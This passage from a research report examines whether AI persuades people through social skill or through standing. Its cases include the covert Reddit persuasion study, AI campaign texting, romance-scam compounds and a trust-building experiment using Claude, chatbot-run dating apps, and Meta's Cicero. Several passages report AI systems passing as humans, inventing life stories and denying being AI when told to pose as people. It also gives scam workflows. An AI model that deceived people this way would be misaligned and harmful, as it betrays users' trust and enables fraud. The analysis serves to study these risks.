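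### The ethics findings and the withheld paper

In April 2024, the university's ethics committee considered the plan along with three other studies, none of which used AI bots. Swissinfo reports that the committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content, but the researchers went ahead anyway. They later told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

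The moderators said they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They also complained that the team had replaced the "values based arguments" that the committee had approved with personalised ones, without going back to the committee. The committee replied that it had investigated and had formally warned the principal investigator. It promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before such experiments. But it judged the risks minimal and thought that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also had no legal power to suppress them.

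Many outsiders took a harsher view. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The research director of a Cornell laboratory that studies online communities worried about the forum, which can hardly work if members suspect they are arguing with bots. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. A university spokesperson told Ho (2025) that the researchers then decided not to publish.

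The team withheld the paper because of how it had obtained the results, and nobody had shown the results to be wrong. Even so, readers have only a short draft, which the team wrote while the experiment was still running and which no journal has peer reviewed. The team did register its plan in advance, which counts in its favour. The draft can support the modest claim that AI comments passed as human on a forum devoted to argument and won deltas about as often as the forum's better commenters do. It can't support an exact multiple of human performance, or any claim about persuading people who would rather be left alone.

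The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without using unwitting subjects. That design is more ethical, but it can't show whether the original poster would have awarded a delta.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaign texting is open campaigning, not an influence operation, even when the voter does not realise that a machine is answering. But campaigns have to interrupt people. Americans received an estimated 15 billion political texts in 2022, about 50 for every phone in the country, according to Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024).

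Campaigns had tried conversational AI before. In 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, used a telephone chatbot called Ashley. *Congressional candidate’s voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* (Swenson, 2023) reported that in a test Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation moved to other subjects.

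By 2026 several firms were selling AI text conversations. One of them, Vector Political, reported over 3 million texts and over 35,000 conversations by the end of October (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). A professional canvasser from the 2026 experiments would need more than three careers to have that many conversations, though many of the AI exchanges were probably much shorter.

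People still did much of the work. Campaign staff supplied the approved material the models drew on and the instructions for engaging voters, and they could read the transcripts. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that in almost all cases a person also wrote and sent the first message, and that the AI took over only if the voter replied. Convos, another vendor, advises its clients to open with a single sentence, an introduction and a question. People thus decided whom to approach and what the campaign stood for, while the AI responded to individual voters.

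Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, paid the firm Daisychain $170,000 for a platform that converses with voters by text. It also describes how the progressive group Swing Left left the conversations to people and used AI for the analysis. Volunteers knocked on doors and recorded voice memos about what voters had told them, and AI software analysed hundreds of the recordings to help campaigns tailor their messages. Both arrangements gather information about what voters care about, which a campaign might find worth paying for even if the conversations changed no votes.

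Some people in the texting business will not use generative AI to converse with voters. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that he thought doing so was unethical. He said a disclaimer would make it "a lot better" but would defeat the purpose. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressives, feared that a bot speaking in a candidate's voice would say something false, or that someone would goad it into saying something horrific. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell voters in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant.

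These objections are partly about reputation and accountability. A candidate has a name and a record, and can lose an election over a bad sentence. A bot that writes in her voice relies on her reputation, and she faces the consequences of its mistakes. Her staff therefore have good reason to approve the material and read the transcripts, however socially skilled the model is.

Tom Carroll, the head of Convos, likened his product to the greatest volunteer a campaign had ever had, and said the firm had worked for ten campaigns in 2025 and about fifty by July 2026. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said that some people talked to its agent for hours. These sales claims are probably true, but they show only that some voters will converse with a bot. To show that the conversations changed votes, a firm would have to randomly choose which voters to text and compare them with those it didn't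 text. A case study of a winning campaign lacks this comparison. Santalucia also said that clients are often reluctant to go public, partly because they can't tell how voters will react, which makes outside checks harder.

### How far 35,000 conversations go

Vector's figures come to about 1.2 conversations for every 100 texts. Santalucia's other figures fit this reasonably well. He said that 5–10% of people respond and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, so 0.5–2% of the people contacted have a long exchange.

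The effect on everybody a campaign texts is then a simple product:

average shift among those texted = share who converse × effect of a conversation

Suppose, for illustration, that each text went to a different person and that a conversation raises support for the candidate by 3 percentage points, about what controlled chats about presidential candidates achieved. Of the 35,000 people who conversed, 1,050 would then come over to the candidate. That is roughly one in 2,900 of the 3 million people texted, or an average shift of 0.035 percentage points.

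The average shift stays small under other assumptions. If the campaigns sent each person three texts, they reached only a million people, and the average shift rises to about 0.1 points, but the number who changed is still 1,050. If a conversation moved people by 13 points, as chatbots did on policy questions in the laboratory, the average shift would be 0.15 points. To produce an average shift of one point among everyone texted at this reply rate, each conversation would have to move support by about 86 points.

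A thousand votes can decide a close race if they all fall in the same district, and texts are cheap enough that a campaign may think them worth sending. The people who reply are not a random sample, though. Supporters may be more willing to chat than opponents, so there may be fewer people to persuade than the calculation assumes, although a chat might still get a supporter to vote.

A campaign gains as much from doubling the share of people who reply as from doubling the effect of each conversation. There is far more room to raise the reply rate, because barely one text in a hundred leads to a conversation. It is uncertain whether better social judgement would raise that rate. A well-judged opening line might help, but so might a sender's name that the recipient recognises.

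*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a field experiment published after the midterms, separates access from skill more clearly. In the experiment, 3,160 people received either an ordinary chatbot or one that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Some of those with the ordinary chatbot also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

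A chatbot can shift opinion a good deal when people debate an issue with it, but very little when it has to wait for a chance to raise the issue. The second approach may have failed because the issue seldom came up or because the chatbot argued more gently. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an argument. This seems right for most people most of the time, but less so for forums like r/changemyview, where people volunteer to argue.

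### Deep canvassing and the value of listening

Vector Political told CBS News that it had trained an AI to "deep canvass". The term comes from door-to-door campaigning, where canvassers ordinarily deliver a short message and move on. A deep canvasser instead asks what the voter thinks, listens without judging, tells a personal story, and invites the voter to reflect on their own experiences and values.

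The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla did much to establish that the method works. In a Miami experiment published in 2016, they found that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In later experiments on attitudes to immigrants, arguments alone had no effect, but adding a non-judgemental exchange of stories produced a small effect that lasted at least four months. Effects that last this long are unusual, and those of the chatbots in the 2026 experiments had mostly faded months later.

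Deep canvassing combines several elements, and the earlier experiments added non-judgemental listening and the stories together, so they could not separate the effects of the two. Listening seemed the obvious explanation because people who feel heard might think harder about the question, become less defensive, and like the persuader more. If deep canvassing worked this way, that would strongly support the view that persuasion needs social judgement, since listening well is close to the centre of that skill.

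Erik Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Roni Porat tested the effect of listening separately in *Listen for a change?* (2025), a field experiment that followed participants over time. Listening helped the two people in each video conversation get on but, as Hackenburg and colleagues noted, it did not make the conversation more persuasive. In Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, Porat says the finding challenges a basic assumption about dialogue across political divides. The article suggests that personal stories may matter more than how people talk to each other.

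One experiment doesn't settle the matter, because listening might matter more over several meetings or in persuading someone to stay for the conversation at all. An experiment can't detect that second effect if its participants have already agreed to talk. But the result removes what had seemed the best example of persuasion through a human social skill.

Given this finding, an AI canvasser loses little if it can only imitate attentive listening. It is at more of a disadvantage if the stories are what persuade people, because it has no experiences of its own to describe. It could pass on the experiences of real supporters and say whose they are, or it could invent a life, as the accounts on r/changemyview did.

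### Messages from friends

People also try to influence others they already know. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, an app called Outvote helped users text their friends to urge them to vote, and randomised part of its system to measure the effect. Schein, Vafa and colleagues analysed the data in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (2021).

The analysis was awkward because real friendships do not follow an experimenter's assignments. Some people who should have received a message did not, and some who should not have received one did. The usual remedy is to divide the difference in turnout between the two groups by the difference in how many people actually got a message:

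effect of a message = (turnout in group A − turnout in group B) / (share messaged in A − share messaged in B)

In an invented example, 51% of group A and 50% of group B voted, while 22% of A and 10% of B received a message. Dividing the 1-point difference in turnout by the 0.12 difference in the share who received a message gives an effect of about 8.3 percentage points among people for whom the assignment determined whether they received one. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any chance error in the turnout figures. Inaccurate turnout records also pulled the estimate towards zero. Schein (2022) describes how the team dealt with both problems using extra information about the app's users and their friends.

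*A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects*, another version of the paper, reports an estimate of 8.3 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 15.3. *Friend-to-friend texting may be the most effective voter mobilization tactic*, from Columbia's Data Science Institute, says that this matches the effect of door-to-door canvassing.

This result calls for caution because the interval is wide and because Schein and colleagues measured whether people voted, not what they believed. Getting a friend to vote is presumably easier than changing his politics. Texts from organisations can raise turnout too. Shaw, Dun and Heise, in *Mobilizing Peripheral Partisan Voters*, found significant effects among evangelical voters in three California districts in 2018. VoteAmerica's *2018 November election warm SMS program evaluation* mentions an earlier randomised test in which "cold" texts to 1.2 million young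 people of colour and unmarried women increased turnout. None of these studies directly compared texts from friends with texts from organisations, so they do not show how much the friendship added.

If friendship does add a good deal, the most likely reason is that people read messages from friends and would be embarrassed to ignore them. These advantages come from the sender's standing as a friend and require no particular technique, so a campaign's chatbot lacks them however well it writes. But friends also know each other, so senders may have used judgement that no campaign could match in choosing whom to text and perhaps what to say. An experiment could separate the effects of standing and judgement by having some people write to their friends in their own words and others send their friends a text written by a model that knew nothing about them.

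## Winning trust over days: the romance-scam experiment

Unlike friends who text each other about voting, romance scammers start as strangers. They have to build a relationship, mostly by text over weeks or months, before they ask for money. This makes their work a harder test for a machine than a single conversation about policy, because the target has to keep coming back. The trade also employs thousands of people, so researchers can ask them how it works.

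Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in South-East Asia. Of these, 115 had done low-level work, most because traffickers forced them to, and 30 had held more senior or specialised roles, such as manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers then ran an experiment, which they reported with the interviews in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). They presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

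### How the scam compounds divide the work

The scams have three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then befriend or court the rest for weeks. Finally, somebody persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. The other 13% ran the division, looked after the technology, laundered the money and handled the final stage. The paper's summary presents the 87% as the share of scam labour in general, but one division isn't enough evidence for that. The basic arrangement does seem common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described similar handovers.

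Much of the social skill in the first two stages came from scripts. One survivor said that workers "just had to copy and paste", though the survivor had also been trained to give victims "emotional value". Managers could quickly put inexperienced recruits to work. A machine that takes over this job therefore more often replaces a frightened person following a script than someone gifted at reading people.

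The final stage, by contrast, went only to the syndicates' most skilled operators, according to insiders. Gressel and colleagues explain that it takes improvisation, close reading of emotional cues and quick responses to resistance. This is the study's best evidence that the work needs social judgement. But the senior staff also managed the fake platforms and the laundering, and a syndicate has an obvious reason to keep coerced workers away from the money, even those who read victims well.

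From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed then said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described trials of more automation, such as one worker using AI to keep several conversations going at once. Nobody reported AI handling the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models.

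### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could do the trust-building by itself. They enrolled 32 volunteers from a university community and its networks, but ten withdrew, leaving 22. The volunteers believed they were taking part in a study of online relationships with two human partners, but one partner was an AI. They exchanged WhatsApp messages with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days.

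The human partners worked at the first author's university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their normal duties. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the AI's messages. Software around it delayed the replies, kept summaries of earlier days, and determined when to revive lapsed conversations. The human and AI partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers had based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

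Participants rated both partners on five-point scales at the end. The AI scored higher on every measure:

| Measure | What the questions were about | p-value | AI's lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Confiding in the partner | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Connection | Feeling more positive and less lonely after chatting | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep a promise | 0.076 | 0.40 |
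| Virtual trust | Comfort in sharing personal details online | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Overall trust | The average of the scales | 0.007 | 0.64 |

The last column follows from the p-values. Every participant rated both partners, so each has a personal gap between the two ratings, and a paired t-test asks whether the average gap differs from zero. Dividing the test statistic by the square root of the sample size gives the average gap in standard deviations:

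lead = t / √n

The AI's lead in overall trust was about 0.64 standard deviations (t ≈ 2.99, n = 22), with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.1. The AI probably won more trust than these human partners, but its advantage could be slight or very large.

The AI's lead was clearest for emotional trust. It also led on whether a partner would keep a promise, which is closer to what this report calls standing, but that lead could have been due to chance. The sample is too small to show that the two leads differ.

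### How far the compliance figures carry

Gressel and colleagues report that 46% of participants complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's, or about ten and four people in a group of 22. They call the difference significant but report neither the counts nor a statistical test.

A rough significance test uses only the participants who complied with one partner and refused the other. In the best case for the AI, all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. Six people then complied only with the AI and nobody only with the human, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). If just one of the four refused the AI, the split becomes seven to one and the probability rises to about 7%, so one person's response can determine whether the result passes the usual 5% threshold.

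The human partners and the AI also recommended different apps, a puzzle app and a productivity app respectively. On the fifth day, the AI's invented character had mentioned helping a friend improve the productivity app, and the request followed on the seventh. Some people may have preferred a productivity app, or found it harder to refuse a favour to somebody who had worked on it.

Other features of the experiment made trust easier for both partners to win. They introduced themselves as members of the study team, which gave them some of the university's credibility. Participants had agreed to keep talking, whereas real targets can stop replying on the first day. Installing a free app also requires much less trust than handing over one's savings.

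The human partners are also a weak benchmark for professional scammers, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. These university staff had six hours of training rather than a scammer's months of practice, and they faced no threats for missing a quota. The results support only the conclusion that an AI can hold a stranger's trust for a week at least as well as a briefly trained person following the same plan. They don't show that AI is two and a half times as good at getting people to comply.

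The researchers had also decided in advance when the AI would ask for something, so it did not have to judge whether a participant was ready. That judgement is one of the main things people have in mind when they say this work needs a human. A week is also short compared with the two years or more that an attacker spent winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used piece of free software.

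### What real networks gave to chatbots

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes "Date Bait", OpenAI's name for a romance scam very probably run from Cambodia. It targeted Indonesian men through social media advertisements for a fake dating service. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There they received both automated messages and messages from human staff using ChatGPT. Once a man seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him for larger and larger payments, in messages that ChatGPT wrote and translated.

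Like the compounds, this network automated first contact the most and kept staff for the stage that brought in the money. It also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and to write daily reports on each target. The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Its investigators thought the targeted advertising was an important reason people responded.

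A second Cambodian network, "False Witness", posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to other scammers. Its staff used ChatGPT mostly for translation, but also to forge attorney registrations and a bar association card. The forgeries gave the network false credentials, which a victim who has just lost money to a charming stranger may want more than charm.

The most automated case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people and handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. The personas conversed without human help but followed a fixed sequence of stages set by the operators.

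The studio also recruited gig workers and mixed them into the same feed, at about one real person to three AI personas. Their main job was to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, so that sceptical users would believe the app was genuine. When they messaged users, a smaller AI model wrote three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio paid the workers for having a face and a real account, which a chatbot lacks, and needed little of their social judgement.

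The apps could automate more than the compounds could, partly because they made money differently. Users bought coins to keep matching and messaging, so the conversations brought in revenue and no specialist had to talk anyone into a single large payment. Anthropic does not say how much users spent or how many believed in their matches. The operators' software tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot, so evidently not everyone was fooled.

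### Why people felt close to the AI

Participants in the week-long experiment described the AI as attentive, positive and a good listener. They sent 70–80% of their messages to it. Gressel and colleagues think its warmth and constant efforts to engage explain much of its success. Close attention to the participant could produce both, but so could constant cheerfulness and availability.

The AI's mistakes favour the second reading. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again, and people readily accepted an excuse such as having a forgetful day. Someone who relied on reading people well would be unlikely to keep their trust after many such mistakes.

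*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) goes further, because the partners in its experiments had no chance to read the participants. The 492 participants, German university students, spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to set questions with what most of them believed was another student. The procedure comes from earlier research on how strangers become close, and some of its questions are much more personal than others. The partner's answers had been written beforehand. Six students wrote one set in a laboratory, and PaLM 2, an older Google model, wrote the other in the voices of six invented students.

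When participants in the study by Kleinert and colleagues thought that both partners were human, they felt closer to the AI than to the human after the personal questions, apparently because the AI's answers disclosed more about the character it was playing. The researchers had predicted that people would feel closer to the human partners, especially on emotional subjects. No partner, human or AI, could respond to anything a participant wrote, so the closeness to the AI did not come from its understanding of the participant.

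The design also prevented the human partners from listening and responding, which might have been their strength, so the experiment can't show that an AI beats an attentive person. But it does show that people can come to feel close to a partner who hasn't read anything they wrote, which undermines using felt closeness to measure social judgement.

### Telling people that the partner is an AI

Kleinert and colleagues told some participants that their partner was an AI, including some who were reading answers written by a human. Being told this made people feel less close to their partner and write shorter answers, though some closeness still developed. An operator who hides the use of AI therefore gains from the deception as well as from the conversation. Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, found that reactions also depended on how good and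 how human-like people thought the answers were.

Some participants suspected the AI during the week, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one knew all along. That could explain why participants felt sure, but not why so many were right, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The conversations must have contained signs of the AI that participants missed or explained away while they had no strong reason to look.

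That would be harder if the models disclosed that they were AI, but whether they do depends on the operator. When models from three companies were instructed to pose as a person, they denied being AI every time the researchers asked them directly.

It also seems to matter whether people chose the machine. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that AI support has an advantage only for people who wanted it. But in two of its experiments, sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. It is less clear how long such effects last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a single exposure to an AI designed to seek a relationship had no detectable effect a month later.

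### High scores on emotional-intelligence tests

Chatbots do score well on tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

Each question describes a short fictional situation and offers a fixed set of answers. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves a man's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether the man is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, sadness or relief, which is the correct answer. Other questions ask what someone should do when they have no friends at a new job or when a colleague is crying.

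Answering a question about a vignette is easier than judging a real relationship because the test's author has left out irrelevant details and included the right answer among the options. Experts or psychological theory determine which answer is right, so a test-taker can do well by knowing what people in general tend to feel. A real acquaintance may be an exception. He also decides what to reveal, and he may be lying. People usually infer feelings from words, but that inference fails when a scammer writes that he misses someone.

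A test score also means something different for a person than for a model. Psychologists value these tests because people who score well also tend to do better in some real encounters. Schlegel and colleagues cite evidence that coworkers see people who know more about emotions as warmer and more competent in workplace conflicts. That link was found in humans, whose knowledge of emotions comes with a lifetime of dealing with other people. We can't assume it holds for a language model, whose training data may also have included the published questions. Schlegel and colleagues rightly claim only that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions.

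A better test of judgement would have a model predict what a particular person will do next, over a long period of contact and with consequences for wrong predictions. Participants in the romance-scam experiment were in contact with the AI for only a week, and the experiment measured how they felt about the AI without testing how well it understood them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People can also become attached to a system they know is a machine, and some have campaigned on its behalf. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

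GPT-4o is not known to have planned to recruit these people. OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked, and in the spring of 2025 had to withdraw an update that made it too flattering. Such training can make a model lovable without the model forming any intention about the people who love it. Its constant availability probably helped too. In the interviews reported in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), people with AI partners valued getting a reply at any hour, without having to ask how the other side felt or fear being judged.

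Such strong attachment is probably unusual among ChatGPT users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which users of Replika, an AI companion app, felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships. Some of the campaigners just preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it.

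The campaign was not an alliance in the sense used here, because GPT-4o could neither offer its supporters anything in return nor abandon them. Its supporters had standing that it lacked, because they were customers who could complain in public and cancel their subscriptions. Their pressure won GPT-4o a reprieve of about six months, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests.

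## Alliances in the game of Diplomacy

Researchers have long used the board game Diplomacy to study whether machines can form alliances, because its players, unlike GPT-4o, can repay or desert their supporters.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. They fight over 34 supply centres, and the first to control 18 wins. Each turn opens with private talks between pairs of players, who can propose or promise anything and don't have to keep their promises. All players then write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect simultaneously. Players still need each other, because all units are equally strong and an attack on a defended province usually fails unless a second unit supports it. The supporting unit can belong to another player, so much of the talk is about who will support whom.

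### How Cicero worked

Meta's Cicero was the first program to play the full game, including its negotiations, at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (*Science*, 2022). The team had already found that a program trained only against copies of itself was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly with several human players, because it ignored the conventions that human allies expected. Cicero therefore also learned from human play, using data from 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included messages, about 12.9 million in all.

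On each turn, a planner predicts what every player will do. It starts from a model that imitates human players, given the board and the conversation so far, and then adjusts for what each player stands to gain. Every possible action gets a weight:

weight = probability that a human would choose it × exp(value to the player / λ)

The weights, scaled to add up to one, are the predicted probabilities. A large λ keeps the prediction close to typical human play, and a small one makes the predicted players pursue their own interests more ruthlessly.

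In an invented example, suppose England has promised to retreat, and the imitation model now gives retreating an 80% chance and attacking 20%. If attacking would gain England nothing extra, the prediction stays the same. If attacking would gain an extra 0.1 and λ is also 0.1, the weight on attacking rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × e, or 0.54. The predicted chance of an attack is then 0.54 / (0.8 + 0.54), or 40%. An extra gain of 0.3 would raise it to 83%. Cicero repeats this calculation many times and averages the results, because each player's best move depends on everyone else's.

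Cicero predicts whether an ally will keep a promise without a separate lie detector. Its imitation model takes the promise into account when predicting the ally's moves, and Cicero then adjusts that prediction for how much the ally could gain by breaking the promise. This is a form of social judgement, though it is based on past games and arithmetic.

The planner then chooses "intents", meaning the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders it seeks from the other player. For the other player, it considers only orders that player is fairly likely to give, and picks those that help Cicero most. Cicero therefore tends to ask for things its partner has some reason to grant.

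A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small even for 2022, writes messages to fit the intents. Experts rated its messages in 126 game situations and found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, against 83% for a version that was given the board but not the intents. Filters then remove messages that are nonsense, contradict the intents, or would hurt Cicero's position, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim.

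This makes the player largely honest, because it talks about moves it plans to make. It can still change its plans after speaking, and the filters let it keep quiet about an attack.

### One negotiated turn

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate Cicero's planning with a turn in which it plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. Both countries would do better to stop fighting. Cicero has just proposed a truce that would free England to deal with Russia and France to deal with Italy, and what it does next depends on England's reply.

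If England agrees to leave the English Channel in exchange for France's fleet returning to the North Atlantic, Cicero, playing France, predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat. Cicero withdraws its own fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

If England answers that it can't trust France after fighting it all game, Cicero estimates about a 90% chance that England will attack. Cicero then keeps its armies on the coast and sends the fleet against Edinburgh.

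In another version, England agrees to leave the Channel if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. This reply sounds as friendly as the first. The planner rejects the condition because vacating both places would leave France too exposed. Cicero still withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies in place.

A cautious human player might well have done the same in each case. Cicero decided what to do by combining what people usually do after such a message with what England would gain by cheating, and it used no theory of England's character.

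Cicero could also win an argument this way. In a test game against one of its makers, it played France and tried to get Tunis from Turkey, which refused to give it up. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey said both were impossible to take, Cicero listed the moves that would capture Rome, and Turkey gave in. The example is a hand-picked success, but it shows that Cicero persuaded by offering the other player a good plan.

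### The league results

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were playing with a program. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Nobody said during a game that they suspected a program, although one player mentioned afterwards that an account might be a bot.

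Meta claimed that people "often favored working with Cicero over other human participants", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Now Zuckerberg's building AIs to destroy us meatbags in grand strategy games*.

The format probably helped Cicero, because players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, which is little time for a person to hold six conversations. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short turns also hid Cicero's mistakes, and that games with longer negotiations would be harder for it. They say that Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn, and did not model how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Cicero still beat most of the human players, who presumably did plan their relationships.

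### More victories, less cooperation

A player can win at Diplomacy through good orders or good diplomacy, and we can't tell from the league results which explains Cicero's success. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Unlike in the league, the human players knew that a program was taking part.

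Before each round of talks, the humans entered their planned orders, and the researchers read Cicero's plans from its own records. Software then translated the messages into statements about moves. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful persuasion if a player gave the suggested order and it was not in that player's original plan. If a player agreed to a move and did not order it, that counted as a broken commitment. The humans also marked their own lies and any messages they received that they believed were lies.

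Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than the humans did with each of the seven powers. The gap was small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

The measures of communication look quite different:

| Measure | Human to human | Human to Cicero | Cicero to human |
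|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 21.1% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| Messages with a broken commitment | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Messages the sender marked as a lie | 2.0% | 5.3% | |
| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 7.1% | | 14.4% |

Counting only lies that senders marked, people lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often per message as they lied to each other. These rates are recalculated from the counts. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided both numbers of lies by all the messages humans sent, which makes it look as if people lied to Cicero six times as often, because people also sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other.

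Humans were about twice as successful as Cicero at changing a human player's plans. About 81% of the cases flagged by the persuasion-detection software were genuine. The figures for broken commitments are less reliable because only about half of the flagged cases were genuine. They suggest that Cicero kept its word at least as well as people did, but they don't show the size of any difference.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether talking helped Cicero. In 180 games between seven copies of the program, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three used ordinary language, sent only statements about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, and the interval around that estimate included zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The test is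 weaker evidence about games against humans, because copies of one program can predict each other fairly well without talking. Still, it makes it hard to credit Cicero's victories to its messages.

### Was it skill or standing?

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins by strategy and has not mastered persuasion or alliance-building. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second.

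Cicero may have rarely persuaded people because it argued badly or asked for the wrong things, or because they did not want to be persuaded by a program. They knew a program was playing, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which powers it controlled. They judged twice as many of its messages to be lies as they did each other's, although it seems to have broken its word less often than they did. This looks more like distrust of a program than a lack of social judgement on Cicero's part. Cicero was also usually about to win, which made it a poor choice of ally however well it wrote.

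An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some players that a human partner was a program, or that a program was human, as Kleinert and colleagues did in their study of closeness. Neither the 2022 league nor the 2024 games show how persuasive Cicero would be when people take it for a person. The league hid Cicero's identity but did not measure persuasion, and the 2024 games measured it among players who had been told that a program was playing.

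The human players' advantage lay in getting others to change their plans, and they showed little skill at spotting lies. They took 162 messages from other humans for lies, but only five of these were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies. They would have caught about three by picking 162 messages at random.

### Cicero as an adviser

If Cicero is better at moves than at messages, people should find its advice on moves more useful. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser for 41 players in twelve games. Each turn, the system randomly gave a player advice on moves, messages, both or neither.

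First-time players accepted 32.6% of the advice on moves but only 6.3% of the suggested messages. Experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. The rates for messages are probably too low, because many players sent the suggested content in their own words. But the game results also suggest that advice on messages was less useful than advice on moves. Players did best when they received both kinds and slightly worse than average when they received only advice on messages. With help, first-time players could compete with experienced players, who would normally have eliminated them early.

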